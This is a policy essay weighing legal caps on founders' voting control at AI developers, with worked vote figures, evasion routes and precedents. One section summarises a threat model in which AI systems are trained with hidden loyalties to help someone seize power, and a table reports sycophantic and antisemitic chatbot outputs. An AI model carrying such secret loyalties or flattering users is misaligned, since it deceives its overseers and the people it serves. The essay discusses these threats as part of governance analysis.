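Investors can avoid a company with unequal voting rights, but a worker who loses a job to an AI system or a hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack has no such choice. Open MIC argues in its May 2026 brief that AI matters too much for a few "founder kings" to govern it without answering to investors or the public. The group wanted limits before the largest developers went public, while investors could still bargain over the terms.

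This is a good reason to regulate AI, but a cap would not give the worker or the hospital a vote. It would shift votes from founders to other shareholders, and at Meta in 2026 the other shareholders rejected all seven proposals about the company's effects on the outside world. Laws that required safety tests, or made developers pay for the damage they cause, would protect outsiders more directly.

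Supporters of a cap can answer that such laws may come too late. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, accept that governments have limited ability to regulate technology that changes this fast. Banking regulation is also a precedent for treating the identity of a company's controller as a public concern. American regulators can stop an unsuitable person from acquiring control of a bank, because a bank's failure hurts people who own none of its stock. But they do this by vetting the controller, not by giving the other shareholders more votes.

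### One person whom nobody can remove

SpaceX launches rockets for NASA and the Pentagon, provides satellite connections in active war zones and develops frontier AI. The business newsletter A Moveable Feed raises the question of what happens when the founder who runs all of this is also a prominent political actor.

People who try to seize power illegally have always needed help from soldiers, officials, engineers and others who can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. A leader could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone at a developer could train hidden loyalties into systems that an army or government later adopts. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy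 or weapons design. The head of an AI developer is well placed to try the second and third.

A cap on founder control could help prevent a coup because shareholders' interests in this case mostly match the public's. A coup attempt would put shareholders' whole investment at risk, so directors who answered to outside shareholders would have strong reason to dismiss a chief executive who was planning one. Directors who owe their seats to that chief executive might not dare, and at SpaceX they could not remove Musk without his own votes.

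However, directors can act only on what they know, and a secret loyalty in an AI system is designed to go unnoticed. Forethought proposes more direct remedies, under which developers would forbid their systems to assist a coup, let auditors search them for secret loyalties, and share the most powerful capabilities among several parties. These measures would also guard against a coup by a rogue employee or a head of government, which a cap on founders' votes would not address.

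Governments could also misuse the fear of a coup. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* suggested that cynical leaders might respond by installing their own allies to supervise AI laboratories. A cap that let officials choose which founders to exempt would invite such misuse. A fixed statutory limit would give officials less discretion, although a government could still pressure whoever held the votes afterwards.

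### Investors who own the whole market

A large pension fund owns a small part of almost every listed company, so damage to the wider economy reduces its returns. Suppose a fund owns 1% of an AI developer and 1% of every other listed company. A rushed release earns the developer $10 billion but costs other listed companies $30 billion, perhaps because criminals use the new model to attack them. The fund gains $100 million from the developer and loses $300 million on its shares in the other companies, so it would vote against the release. A founder who owns 10% of the developer and little else gains $1 billion and would vote for it.

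The fund probably owns shares in the developer's rivals too, so it gains little when one company beats another to market and has less reason to want a race. Open MIC's claim that multi-class shares harm the broader economy is compatible with this argument, although its brief emphasizes unchecked decisions by founders.

The argument applies only to harms that reduce the value of listed companies. If an AI system eliminates jobs that paid $30 billion a year, and employers keep $20 billion of that as extra profit, the fund gains while the workers lose. A diversified investor also has no financial reason to care about people in countries where it owns nothing. Judging by the results at Meta, the managers who cast a fund's votes have so far shown limited interest in such harms.

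### Would outside shareholders want faster releases?

Opponents of a cap fear that giving shareholders more power would make a cautious developer less cautious. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies their theory to OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the theory, even shareholders with a conscience can end up supporting a harmful strategy. Suppose a bidder offers $110 a share for a company trading at $100, and plans to raise profits by dropping its safety work. Someone with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by accepting. This shareholder would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm, but has perhaps a one in 100,000 chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds. Refusing therefore has an expected value of only five cents, so the shareholder sells. Directors who expect such a bid drop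 the safety work first, to keep their jobs.

Hart and Zingales suggest dual-class shares as one of several defences for a founder who wants the company to stay responsible. A cap would take that defence away. Anthropic's founders seem to have had a similar aim. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

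Founders with a small stake also lose less money when they choose caution. If delaying a model for a month costs Anthropic $1 billion, its seven founders bear about $100 million of that, and would bear about $20 million once they had given away the shares they have pledged. But they would bear an equally small share of the company's losses from recklessness, so the argument depends on their character and that of whoever holds the votes after them.

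Founder control also doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The founders had already arranged to keep control when the company published that plan, so shareholder pressure can hardly be the main reason for its hurry.

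### Who would get the votes?

The strictest cap would be a rule of one share, one vote. The table shows who would then hold the largest known voting blocks at each developer if nobody bought or sold stock.

| Developer | Largest blocks under one share, one vote |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk, about 42% to 50% |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, 13.5% |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, roughly 10% together |
| Anthropic | Amazon, 14.6%; Google, 13.4%; the seven co-founders, roughly 10% together |
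| OpenAI | Microsoft, about 27%; the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% (October 2025 figures) |

At SpaceX the rule would change little in practice. If Musk had 45% of the votes and holders of 80% of the other shares took part in an election, those holders would cast 44% of all votes and lose to him even if they all agreed. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders would need the support of the large fund managers.

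At Anthropic and OpenAI, a general rule of equal voting would mainly empower the companies' suppliers. If Anthropic's non-voting stock gained equal votes, Amazon and Google would together have 28% of the votes, almost three times as many as the founders, and Google develops competing models. The rule would also end the trust's right to choose most of Anthropic's directors and the foundation's right to choose OpenAI's. A narrower cap could exempt the trust and the foundation and leave non-voting stock alone, but it would no longer be a general rule of equal voting.

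Suppliers already have a great deal of power without votes. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A developer that depends this heavily on a few cloud companies has to consider their wishes, whoever elects its board.

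A large company can hire most of a smaller developer's staff without a shareholder vote. In 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the employees of Inflection, an AI start-up. *AI Governance* (2026), an essay by the venture capital fund Variant, uses this case to show that a company can lose its stated mission when its people leave.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board tested the difference between legal and practical control in November 2023. According to Fried and Reiter's reconstruction from press reports, directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI told Altman on a video call at noon on 17 November that they had dismissed him as chief executive and as a director. Greg Brockman, the board's chairman, resigned in protest, leaving four directors: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo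 and Tasha McCauley.

The directors were in a very strong legal position. Microsoft owned 49% of the operating business but had no say in the decision and learned of it only minutes beforehand. OpenAI had told all its investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". When an executive objected that the board's duty could not be to let the company die, one director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

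But the directors could not make anyone work for them. Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. On 19 November the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, also signed. On the night of 21–22 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep a seat.

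Sam Altman won his 2023 dispute with OpenAI's board without super-voting shares, so a cap would not have weakened him. Opponents of a cap can fairly conclude that a founder whom the staff will follow keeps much of their power regardless of the voting rights in the charter. Adams and Ferreira found that chief executives last about as long at dual-class companies as at others, which also suggests that votes are only part of what keeps a founder in office.

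Informal power can work against founders too. Adam Neumann controlled the office-rental company WeWork through super-voting shares, but he resigned as chief executive in September 2019 after its planned IPO collapsed and SoftBank, its largest investor, turned against him. SoftBank had leverage because WeWork urgently needed money. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before its IPO, according to Mowshowitz, so its investors have less of this leverage, at least until it has to pay for its computing.

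A founder with super-voting shares can keep control after losing everyone else's support, but informal power depends on that support. Altman's dismissal from OpenAI would have stood if employees had been indifferent to him, whereas Zuckerberg could refuse to leave Meta even if all its employees and outside shareholders wanted him to go. A cap therefore matters most when a founder has lost the staff's support, which could well happen to a founder who was using AI for an illegal purpose.

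### Did OpenAI guard against the wrong people?

According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from ordinary shareholders but not from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a large stake in future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without. If they dislike a decision, engineers can leave and a cloud company can withhold its servers, while an ordinary investor can only complain or sell.

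OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. A sale of their shares that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. During the crisis, investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering marking OpenAI's equity down to zero. The chapter suggests this gave the staff a strong reason to want Altman back.

That is plausible, but the chapter describes its account of motives as speculation. Employees may also have trusted Altman, or resented a board that barely explained itself. Ninety-one percent of the staff signed a letter, but their signatures don't show which of these reasons motivated them.

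The chapter considers changing financial incentives instead of voting rights. A developer could give employees more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if accidents happened. But someone would have to measure safety, and the board might measure it generously. Such awards also usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers could take decades to appear. A developer could also issue debt that costs it more if it abandons its mission. One proposed type of bond needs no repayment if the company meets its social goals. Another turns into stock, diluting the existing owners, if the founders give up the mission. Few investors are likely to lend on such terms at the scale AI requires. The chapter concludes that if citizens think AI is a serious threat, they should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

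Its argument weakens both the case for a cap and the case against one. If employees and suppliers are the main source of pressure for profit, that pressure will remain whether or not the law limits founders' votes.

### Fried and Reiter on Anthropic's trust

A cap that exempted Anthropic's trust would leave the trust as the main check on the company. Fried and Reiter doubt that such bodies work. They study "guardians", people who answer only to themselves and may put a company's mission ahead of its investors. Critics usually worry that guardians will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter add the opposite danger, that guardians will do too much, harming investors and setting back their own mission.

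The paper's first example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for two decades. In 2021 the board decided, over Unilever's objections, to announce that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, the opposite of what the board wanted. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

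They see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety, but Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and several researchers known for caution later founded competing companies. This example is less convincing, because nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had done nothing, and the researchers might have left anyway. Two companies are also very little evidence for a theory of how guardians fail.

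Anthropic differed because a large enough majority of its stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". They expect it to deter the trust from acting unreasonably, and think investors would hesitate to use it if humanity were really in danger. Anthropic has never published the required majority.

Their paper appeared in May 2026, before the founders received their special share, which may have changed who can use the switch. Each founder then owned a little less than 2% of the company, so the other investors might have been able to overrule the trust without any of them. The founders now have about 57% of the general vote, so if the switch depends on that vote, nobody else can use it without them. And if Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can overrule the trust together, the employees whom the *Harvard Law Review*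 chapter calls superstakeholders have gained a formal say over the body that is supposed to resist commercial pressure.

Fried and Reiter also warn regulators that restraint at one or two developers may achieve little, because "unguarded" rivals will take up the profitable projects they abandon. A careful founder's restraint has the same limit. If Anthropic holds back a dangerous model and a competitor releases a similar one a few months later, the founders' control has only delayed the danger by those months.

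### How the developers have behaved

The next table compares some of the five developers' actions between January 2025 and February 2026. xAI was still separate from SpaceX for almost all of that time, and Anthropic's founders did not yet have extra votes.

| Developer | Who controlled the board | Safety commitments | Releases and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust and shareholders | Dropped its practice of pausing work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable one | Released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution; disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude |
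| OpenAI | Nonprofit | Said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Postponed an open-weight model for more safety tests; withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | Dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its safety report |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Published a framework for withholding high-risk models | Had internal rules that let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children, which it removed after Reuters asked about them |
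| xAI | Musk | Published its final safety framework three months after its own deadline | Released Grok 4 without a safety report; Grok posted antisemitic messages |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that no founder controlled through votes, received somewhat better safety grades. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, gave them each a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. But even if control made no difference, ranking the five companies at random would put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places one time in ten.

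Other explanations fit at least as well. The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI chose unusual structures because they were worried about AI, and that worry may also explain the companies' conduct. The institute also counts a company's legal structure in its grades, which makes the comparison partly circular. Zhipu, the Chinese developer whose shares each carry one vote, also got a D.

Changes within one company are a little more informative. Anthropic weakened its pause policy in February 2026, when it had neither public shareholders nor founders with extra votes. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition, and OpenAI's clause about rivals refers to competition directly. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development across the industry. Variant points out that a coordinated slowdown would also have preserved Anthropic's lead, so the call does not show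 whether the company would accept a real loss.

A cap is supposed to produce an ordinary company whose outside shareholders choose the board, and none of the five was one. Microsoft and Amazon come closest, but neither was a leader in training frontier models. It is therefore impossible to tell from the record whether Meta or xAI would have been more careful under a cap. Anthropic may eventually provide a better test, because its founders gained control in November 2026 and outsiders can compare its conduct before and after. But it listed its shares on the same day, so the effects of the two changes will be hard to separate.

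### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters and opponents of a cap mostly agree that a founder who cannot be removed could be dangerous. They disagree about whether outside shareholders with the power to remove a founder would use it to benefit people who own no shares.

The answer probably depends on which danger the cap is meant to prevent. Shareholders would want to stop a founder who planned to seize power, diverted the company's systems to a private cause or became unfit to run the company, because these threaten their investment. They would have much less reason to stop a founder who released a risky but profitable model, and might replace one who refused to. Someone who thinks the main danger from AI is a single person's ambition should therefore favour a cap more than someone who thinks it is a race for profit.

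Safety rules that bind every developer would address the race between them more directly than a cap would, without requiring lawmakers to guess whether a founder is more careful than the shareholders. The rules would be less useful against a founder willing to break the law, because someone inside the company would still need the authority to remove that person quickly. A cap could help provide that authority if the directors elected by outside shareholders knew what the company's systems were doing.

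## How would such a cap be written, and could it be evaded?

As of early December 2026, no bill in Congress would cap founders' votes at AI developers. Anyone writing one would have to decide which companies to cover, what counts as control and what kind of limit to set. The kind of limit matters because a rule that ended Mark Zuckerberg's majority at Meta could leave Elon Musk's at SpaceX almost unchanged. A limit on votes per share is the easiest to evade, since a company can issue shares that carry votes but no claim on profits.

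### Which companies would it cover?

A federal cap could define the companies it covers by using either or both of the tests in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025). The act covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those whose annual revenue, with affiliates, is above $500 million. Revenue is easier to audit, but a laboratory can build a dangerous model before it has many customers. Computing power measures the danger more directly, but it gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would gradually reach smaller companies. A cap that applied only to companies meeting both tests would exempt a start-up like Thinking Machines Lab for as long as its sales stayed low, even if its founder's shares carry 100 votes each, as press reports described.

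The law would also have to reach parent companies. Otherwise SpaceX could put its AI business in a wholly owned subsidiary with one vote per share, and Musk would still control it through the parent. But a cap on the parent would also change who controls its other businesses, such as rockets and satellites at SpaceX or search at Alphabet. Congress could avoid this by requiring such companies to separate their AI businesses first, but that would be a much bigger intervention than changing voting rights.

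A cap that covered only listed companies would be simplest, because they already publish who holds their votes. But it would leave out OpenAI for now and give other founders a reason to stay private.

### What would count as control?

A cap on votes alone would leave Musk with much of his power. If a law cut his share of the combined vote to 30%, his Class B shares would still let him fill five of SpaceX's nine board seats and block his own removal. The law's definition of control therefore has to include the rights to elect and remove directors.

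American banking law has a broader test of this kind. It treats a company as controlling a bank if the company has 25% of any class of voting shares, can elect a majority of the directors, or has a controlling influence over the bank's management. The last condition catches unusual arrangements but makes the law less predictable, because a regulator has to judge each case.

The definition must also specify when several people count as one. Larry Page and Sergey Brin each have about a quarter of Alphabet's votes, so a 30% cap on individuals would affect neither. Federal disclosure rules already treat people who agree to vote together as a group, but longtime partners may not need an agreement to do so. A statute could treat co-founders and close relatives as a group unless they prove otherwise.

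Proxies raise a similar problem. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that Dario Amodei votes 4.6 million shares that he no longer owns. They belong to donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity, and agreements with the funds let him keep the votes. A cap that counted only the shares a founder owns would miss these votes.

A broad definition would abolish the rights of Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation to choose directors. An exemption for independent bodies would preserve those rights, but founders could then set up trusts run by their friends. Congress could limit the exemption to bodies whose members have no financial stake in the company, don't work there, and don't owe their seats to the founders. OpenAI's foundation would fail this test if it still shares most of its directors with the company. Anthropic's trust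 might fail a stricter test based on who can overrule it, since Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can.

### Four caps applied to four companies

The results depend on how much of each company the founders own, and Musk's stake is clearer now than at the IPO. In August 2026 he disclosed that he had 48.4% of SpaceX's shares and more than 82% of its votes, according to trend.at's *Pflichtmitteilung* (2026). InternetUA's *Маск володіє 48,4% SpaceX* (2026) reports that trusts for which he is trustee hold 849.5 million Class A and 3.92 billion Class B shares. He also has 1.30 billion restricted Class B shares, which he would normally have to meet conditions to keep, and options on another 350 million. Without the restricted shares and options his stake would be about 41%, which probably explains why some earlier reports put it at 42%.

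The table applies four sample caps:

- **Ratio:** no share may carry more than five votes.
- **Ceiling:** no person or group may have more than 30% of the votes, or more than their economic interest if that is higher.
- **Minimum stake:** extra votes end when the founders together own less than 10% of the equity.
- **Expiry:** extra votes end seven years after the IPO.

Each figure is the founders' share of the general vote after the cap, assuming non-voting stock stays non-voting. The figures for Anthropic and Alphabet are approximate.

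| Cap | SpaceX (Musk) | Anthropic (seven co-founders) | Meta (Zuckerberg) | Alphabet (Page and Brin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 57% | 60.8% | Just over 50% |
| Ratio | 75% | 15%, or 57% if the company splits the founders' share | 44% | A little over a third |
| Ceiling | 48% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Minimum stake | 82.3% | 15% | 60.8% | Too close to call |
| Expiry | 82.3% until June 2033 | 57% until November 2033 | 13.5%, since the date passed in 2019 | Roughly 10%, since the date passed in 2011 |

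None of these caps would end Musk's control in practice, because he would win almost every election even with one vote per share. They would therefore have the least effect at the company where one person has the most power. Only a rule that removed his separate rights over the board, or limited his votes to less than his economic interest, would make much difference there.

A cap on votes per share would have to be well below ten to have any effect at Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX, since the high-vote shares at all three carry ten votes each. Hong Kong's old limit of ten would have changed nothing at any of them.

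A cap must specify whether its percentage applies to the original total of votes or to the votes that still count after the cut. Zuckerberg has about 3.42 billion votes and the other shareholders have 2.2 billion. If the law let him cast 30% of the original 5.62 billion, he would have 1.69 billion votes, which is 43% of those that still count. To hold him to 30% of the votes that count, the law must cut his votes to about 945 million. If 80% of the other votes were cast, he would then still win with the support of about 23% of them. In the 2026 vote on equal voting, only about 15% sided with him, so he would probably have lost.

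A minimum stake would affect Anthropic most. Its founders owned 10% before the IPO, but new shares have since diluted their stake to about 9.2%. To get back to 10%, they would have to buy roughly $12 billion of stock at the IPO price. A minimum set in dollars, like Hong Kong's HK$4 billion test, would not constrain them, because their shares were worth about $140 billion at that price.

### Why a limit on votes per share fails at Anthropic

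Anthropic's founders hold one Class F share, whose votes always equal 50.1% of the total. It has 100.4 votes for every 100 that Class A shareholders have. A limit of five or ten votes per share would seem to end this arrangement.

But Anthropic could replace the single share with many. Suppose it gave the founders 101 new shares for every 100 Class A shares, each with one vote and no claim on profits. The founders would have 101 of 201 votes, or 50.2%, and the company would comply even with a strict rule of one vote per share. With ten votes on each new share, they would need only 11 for every 100 Class A shares.

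The ratio works at Meta because each of Zuckerberg's votes comes with a tenth of a share's claim on profits, so votes cost him money, but it fails wherever a company can create votes that cost nothing. A better rule would limit a group's percentage of the votes to a multiple of its percentage of the equity. With a multiple of two, Anthropic's founders would be limited to about 18% of the votes, Zuckerberg to 27%, and Page and Brin to roughly 20%. Musk would keep his 82.3%, because twice his stake is 97%.

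### What if Anthropic had used ten-vote shares?

Conventional ten-vote shares would have given Anthropic's founders a bare majority of the votes, which they would lose by keeping their promise to give away 80% of their stock.

Lichtenberg counts about 1.69 billion founders' shares and estimates a total of 16.9 billion before the IPO, including options and other stock not yet issued. If the founders' shares had carried ten votes each and everyone else's one, the founders would have had about 52.5% of the votes. Anthropic then issued 1.10 billion new Class A shares to the public and 313 million Class N shares to seven companies in the chip and cloud industries. Those new shares would have cut the founders' share of the votes to 50.3%. Existing shareholders also sold 23.6 million shares in the IPO. If the founders had sold all of those, they would have lost their majority, with 49.9%.

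If the founders gave away 80% of their stock, they would own 1.8% of the company. If the donated shares became ordinary ones, as they do at most dual-class companies, the founders would have 15.8% of the votes. These figures assume every share votes. If Class N had stayed non-voting, the founders would have had about 64% of the votes after the IPO and about 24% after the gifts.

The Class F share removes this link between giving away wealth and losing control. People who think control should follow money will mainly object to it for this reason, but those who want founders to give their wealth away may prefer it to ten-vote shares, which would give founders a reason to delay. A law that required ten-vote shares might also lead the founders to use funds like the one whose shares Dario Amodei still votes. To prevent this, the law would have to end the extra votes when a founder gives up the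 economic interest in the shares, whoever votes them afterwards.

### Equal votes on safety matters only

A narrower law would leave founders in control of the business but require one vote per share on a few safety questions. These might include weakening a published safety policy, choosing an outside safety auditor, and electing one or two directors responsible for safety. Hong Kong applies one vote per share in a similar way to changes to a company's constitution and the election of independent directors.

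Shareholders are badly placed to decide most safety questions. They usually meet once a year, they cannot see confidential test results, and the board or the managers decide when to release a model. At Meta, they have shown little interest in proposals about harm to the public. Electing a safety director is the most promising item, because a director can see confidential information and act between meetings. A majority of the board could still outvote that director, so the law would have to guarantee the director access to information and perhaps a right to report to a regulator.

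Giving every share equal votes would change little at SpaceX, where Musk would still have about 48% of the vote. There the law would have to exclude the founder's shares from the vote and let the remaining shareholders choose the director.

### Three federal precedents

The closest precedent is the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. In the 1920s a few financiers used chains of holding companies to control much of the American electricity and gas supply with little of their own money. Suppose a financier owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second company, which owns 51% of a utility. The financier controls the utility with 13% of its equity, even though every share at every level has one vote.

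The Act required the SEC to make sure these groups did not "unfairly or inequitably distribute voting power among security holders." It also generally required new common stock to carry at least equal votes. It applied to existing companies, and the SEC broke up many of them. In *American Power & Light Co. v. SEC* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld the SEC's order to dissolve two holding companies. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

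Congress singled out utilities because of their importance to the public, and a cap on AI developers would single out an industry for the same reason. But Congress acted after the Federal Trade Commission had spent seven years documenting how holding companies overcharged utilities and misled investors. Nobody has comparable evidence that founders' voting control at AI developers has caused harm.

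Section 18(i) of the Investment Company Act of 1940 is the simplest model. It requires nearly every share that a mutual fund or similar company issues to be voting stock with equal votes. In 2023 a federal appeals court relied on it to strike down a fund's rule that took votes away from anyone who acquired 10% or more of its shares. A short general rule can therefore block devices that nobody foresaw when it was written. But the case for unequal votes was much weaker for investment funds, which have no founder with a long-term plan to protect.

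The Bankruptcy Code provides the weakest support. A company that reorganizes under Chapter 11 must ban non-voting stock in its charter and distribute votes among its classes of stock in an "appropriate" way. Such a ban would have stopped Snap from selling only non-voting shares, but the Code does not require equal votes. An AI developer could comply with the ban by giving the public one vote per share and its founder ten.

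### Why Congress would probably have to act

The SEC cannot easily impose a cap by itself, because the D.C. Circuit ruled in 1990 that the agency had no power to regulate voting rights through listing rules. Shobe and Shobe also write that the SEC lacks the statutory authority to deal with dual-class shares. The exchanges could adopt a cap voluntarily, but each would risk losing listings to the other.

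Under a long-standing rule, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its shareholders' votes, wherever the company does business, so California could not readily set the voting rights of a Texas or Delaware corporation. Delaware could limit votes at companies incorporated there, but a company could avoid the limit by reincorporating in another state. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, according to the Council of Institutional Investors (CII).

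### What would happen to existing structures?

Exempting existing companies would make a law easier to pass but would defeat most of its purpose. All four companies in the table would be exempt, and the cap would apply mainly to OpenAI and future developers. The exemption would also need an early cut-off date, such as the day a sponsor introduced the bill. Without one, other companies would hurry to create special shares while Congress debated. This can be done quickly, as Anthropic's founders needed only a few weeks to obtain theirs.

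If Congress covered existing companies, founders would probably sue, claiming that the government had taken their property without paying for it. The 1946 decision would help the government, and so would the fact that founders would keep their shares and all their profits. A transition of several years would strengthen the government's case by giving companies time to rearrange their contracts and find new directors. But it would also give founders time to profit from control before losing it, as critics of time-based sunsets warn.

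### How founders could avoid a cap

**Staying private.** A founder who can raise enough money privately could easily avoid a cap that applies only to listed companies. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion privately. Six months later, its IPO and the share sale alongside it raised nearly twice as much, so a listing still has advantages, but few developers need that much. Congress could extend the cap to private companies above a certain size. Federal law already requires a company to report to the public once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, not counting employees who received their shares as pay. Investors can get around that threshold by pooling their money in a fund, which counts as one holder, so a test based on revenue or computing power would work better.

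A developer could try to avoid the cap by putting a foreign parent company on top of its American business. Under existing tax law, the government taxes such a parent as an American company if the old shareholders own at least 80% of it. A voting law could copy that test, or it could apply to any developer that sells its models in the United States. The second approach would also cover foreign companies that never had a connection with American corporate law, and their governments might object.

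A founder can give up extra votes and keep much of the same power through side contracts. Shobe and Shobe found that about 6% of the dual-class companies they studied gave insiders a veto over some board decisions. At Warner Music, insiders could veto mergers, large debts and the hiring of a chief executive until their stake fell below 10%. At loanDepot, a mortgage lender, the extra votes had a five-year limit, but the founder and an investment fund could keep nominating four of the seven directors as long as they owned enough stock.

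A cap would therefore have to override contracts that give a founder power over the board, but it could not override every contract that gives someone influence. Zinner reports that the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as its chips reached delivery milestones. Such a deal gives a supplier some leverage, but it is an ordinary way to finance a purchase. The law could exempt such deals by covering rights to nominate directors, dismiss executives and veto the board's general decisions, but not the terms of individual loans and sales.

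**Allied holders.** A founder who hit a 30% ceiling could give or sell shares to friends who each stayed below it. A regulator would then have to prove that they had agreed to vote together, which is hard without a written agreement. The law could presume an agreement when the friends received their shares as a gift or at a discount. It should not count supporters who bought their own stock towards the founder's limit. In November 2025, more than 75% of the votes cast at Tesla favoured a new pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion. A cap on founders' votes would not, and should not, stop shareholders from choosing to support a founder.

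A general test of "controlling influence" would cover more ways of evading the cap than a list of prohibited devices, but it would give officials discretion that a government could misuse. A numerical limit on votes and board seats, with a short list of banned contracts, would let some founders evade the cap but would be harder to abuse.

### The nearest proposals

CII has drafted federal legislation to impose the seven-year limit it asked the exchanges for, with the same extension vote by each class of stock. The draft covers every industry and sets no limit on a founder's votes in the meantime. If Congress applied it only to future listings, it would not cover SpaceX or Anthropic, and it would cover OpenAI only if OpenAI listed with unequal votes.

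The extension vote also has a weakness at companies whose founders own ordinary shares, because they can vote those shares for the extension. Anthropic's founders would automatically win the Class F vote, since they hold the only Class F share. They also own roughly 15% of Class A, so they would need the support of only about 41% of the other Class A stock. Musk holds about 12% of SpaceX's Class A shares. Excluding founders' shares from the ordinary class's vote would solve this.

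Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act is much more drastic. It would put half of each AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales into a public fund, through a one-time tax payable in stock. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the text Sanders released on 18 June. The president would appoint the fund's seven board members and the Senate would confirm them. The board could use the fund's votes to oppose decisions that threatened widespread job losses, but could not sell the stock. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations, and the bill has rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax.

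The bill would reduce some founders' voting power without capping anyone's votes. If Meta did not separate its AI business and gave the fund one new ordinary share for every share now outstanding, the fund would own half of the company but have only 31% of the votes, because Zuckerberg's shares would still carry ten votes each. His share of the votes would fall from 60.8% to about 42%. At Anthropic, new Class A shares would not reduce the founders' 50.1%, because all Class A shares divide the other 49.9% of the votes among themselves. To give the public half of the votes, the law would have to override the companies' charters as well as transfer the stock.

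CII's proposal would move power to private shareholders, who mostly care about returns, while Sanders's bill would move it to presidential appointees. The appointees could consider workers and public safety, but they would also add to the president's influence over AI. The bill is therefore a poor remedy for someone who supports a cap mainly to keep advanced AI out of one person's hands. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, although President Trump had also spoken of the government taking stakes in AI companies.
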